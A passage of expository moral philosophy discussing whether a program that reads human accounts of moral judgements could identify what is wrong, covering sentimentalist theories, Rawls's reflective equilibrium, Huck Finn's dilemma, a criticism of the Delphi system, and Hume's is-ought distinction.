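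Sentimentalists can also supply a premise linking what people condemn to what is wrong. Those who say that people's actual feelings make acts wrong face most of the same problems as the relativist. Others appeal to how people would feel if they were impartial and well informed, which allows the majority to be wrong about slavery. But written accounts record people's actual feelings, so a program would have to estimate how slaveholders would have felt if they had fully understood what they were doing and had no money at stake.

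### Working from both ends

In Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, you start with judgements you are fairly confident about and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever seems less secure, and carry on until they fit together. The judgements you start with therefore don't have to be correct. Huck could have used this method on his rule about property and his strong feeling about Jim, but he never considered giving up the rule.

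A program that reads accounts could help with much of this work. It could collect judgements about thousands of cases, including ones a philosopher wouldn't think of, and show the accounts behind them. It could also point out where people treat two similar cases differently. Delphi's critics did a similar check by hand when they found that it gave the same judgement about $15,000 and $15 million of Christmas presents.

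Used this way, the method survives the objection about moral progress, because any judgement can change, including one that nearly everyone shares. But it doesn't guarantee a good result. A slaveholder who began with different convictions might have reached consistent principles that permitted slavery. Defenders of the method reply that we should also test our principles against scientific facts and rival moral theories, which would have made the slaveholder's position harder to maintain, though perhaps not impossible.

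Hume argued that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" alone. Someone who judges that theft is wrong already starts from an "ought" and can draw moral conclusions from it. A program starts from the fact that people judge theft to be wrong, which is an "is". Anyone who reads its results therefore has to decide which of those judgements to accept.
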